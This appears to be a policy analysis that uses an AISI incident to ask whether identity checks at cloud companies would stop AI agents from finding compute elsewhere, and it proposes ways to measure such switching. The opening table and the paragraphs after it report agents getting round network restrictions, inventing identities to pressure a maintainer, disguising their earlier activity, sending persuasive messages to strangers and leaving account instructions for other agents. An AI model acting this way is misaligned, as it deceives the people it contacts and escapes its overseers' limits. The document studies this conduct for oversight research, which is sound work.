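| Obstacle | What the agent did next | Result |
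|---|---|---|
| A hard task, which faulty instructions in some runs made look impossible within the rules | Looked for a solution outside the exercise | It began acting against real people |
| Network restrictions at GitHub, the site that hosted the project | Connected through a service that hides where traffic comes from | It got past some restrictions, and the traffic set off AISI's alarm |
| A maintainer who had to approve the code | Invented several identities to press for approval | The maintainer refused |
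| A public challenge to its proposed code | Edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and considered taking a new identity | It didn't get the code accepted |
| Strangers who had to open its files | Sent messages meant to persuade them | One suspicious recipient opened the code in a secure, isolated environment |
| AISI's intervention | Nothing further | AISI ended every run |

The faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended. Most of the table supports the sceptics. A refusal seldom ended the attempt, and the agent readily invented new people. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them, so they avoided whatever obstacle GitHub's sign-up had posed to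 the first agent.

The second row is the defenders' best evidence. When the agent switched to a less restricted connection, it also became easier to notice, because ordinary research traffic doesn't leave AISI's systems that way. The alarm came on the morning of 28 July. AISI's staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within about an hour of discovery they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. The unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, so the agents had up to three days before the alarm. AISI admits that it relied on general security monitoring and had nothing designed to watch the exercise as it ran.

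This response was possible because AISI controlled the machines. If the agent had been renting servers from a careless host abroad, people responding to the same alarm would have had to email the host and ask it to act.

The maintainer's refusal was the only barrier that stopped the agent on its main route, and the maintainer kept refusing under repeated pressure. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant. A busy or trusting maintainer might have accepted the code. The agent kept trying this project instead of trying hundreds of others, so the case is little evidence of how long it would take to find the maintainer who is easiest to persuade.

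AISI can't yet say how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. The agents were also seeking a solution to a puzzle and didn't need income, so the case shows persistence after refusals more clearly than it shows how an agent would replace a lost supplier. The case also doesn't give a rate of switching. The figures imply that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) included unsanctioned actions, but to calculate a rate we would need to know how many agents met an obstacle and stopped. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic have the same limitation, because agents that give up at the first refusal don't get reported.

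### Measuring the switch

Researchers could measure $r$ and $s$ in a closed market with simulated banks, exchanges, hosts and human helpers. Each agent would have a job that pays for its compute. After a week, the researchers would close the route that half the agents were using and leave the other half alone as a comparison. They would record how many agents found another route, how long it took, how much compute they recovered and how many alarms they triggered. Repeating the test with two or three routes closed would show whether agents eventually run out of alternatives. Some agents should hold their own weights and others should pay for each request.

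Researchers can't learn from a simulated market how much compute careless sellers have. They could instead study a country that starts requiring identity checks at its cloud companies, counting fraudulent and automated accounts at those companies, at foreign companies and at small hosts before and after the change. If the count fell by 100 at the companies with checks and rose by 30 elsewhere, relative to previous trends, about 30% of the lost accounts would have moved. Researchers would also need to estimate how much compute each account used, since 30 large accounts could use more than 100 small ones. They should keep counting for at least a year after the change, because the December 2022 booter seizures would have looked like a success to anyone who stopped after a month.

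The sceptics' case would be strong if agents with one route left recovered nearly all their compute within days and raised few alarms. Governments would then gain little from checks at the largest companies unless the checks also covered smaller sellers. If agents typically recovered only a fifth of their compute, checks at the large companies alone would remove at least 80% of the compute those agents had been using there, even if every agent switched.
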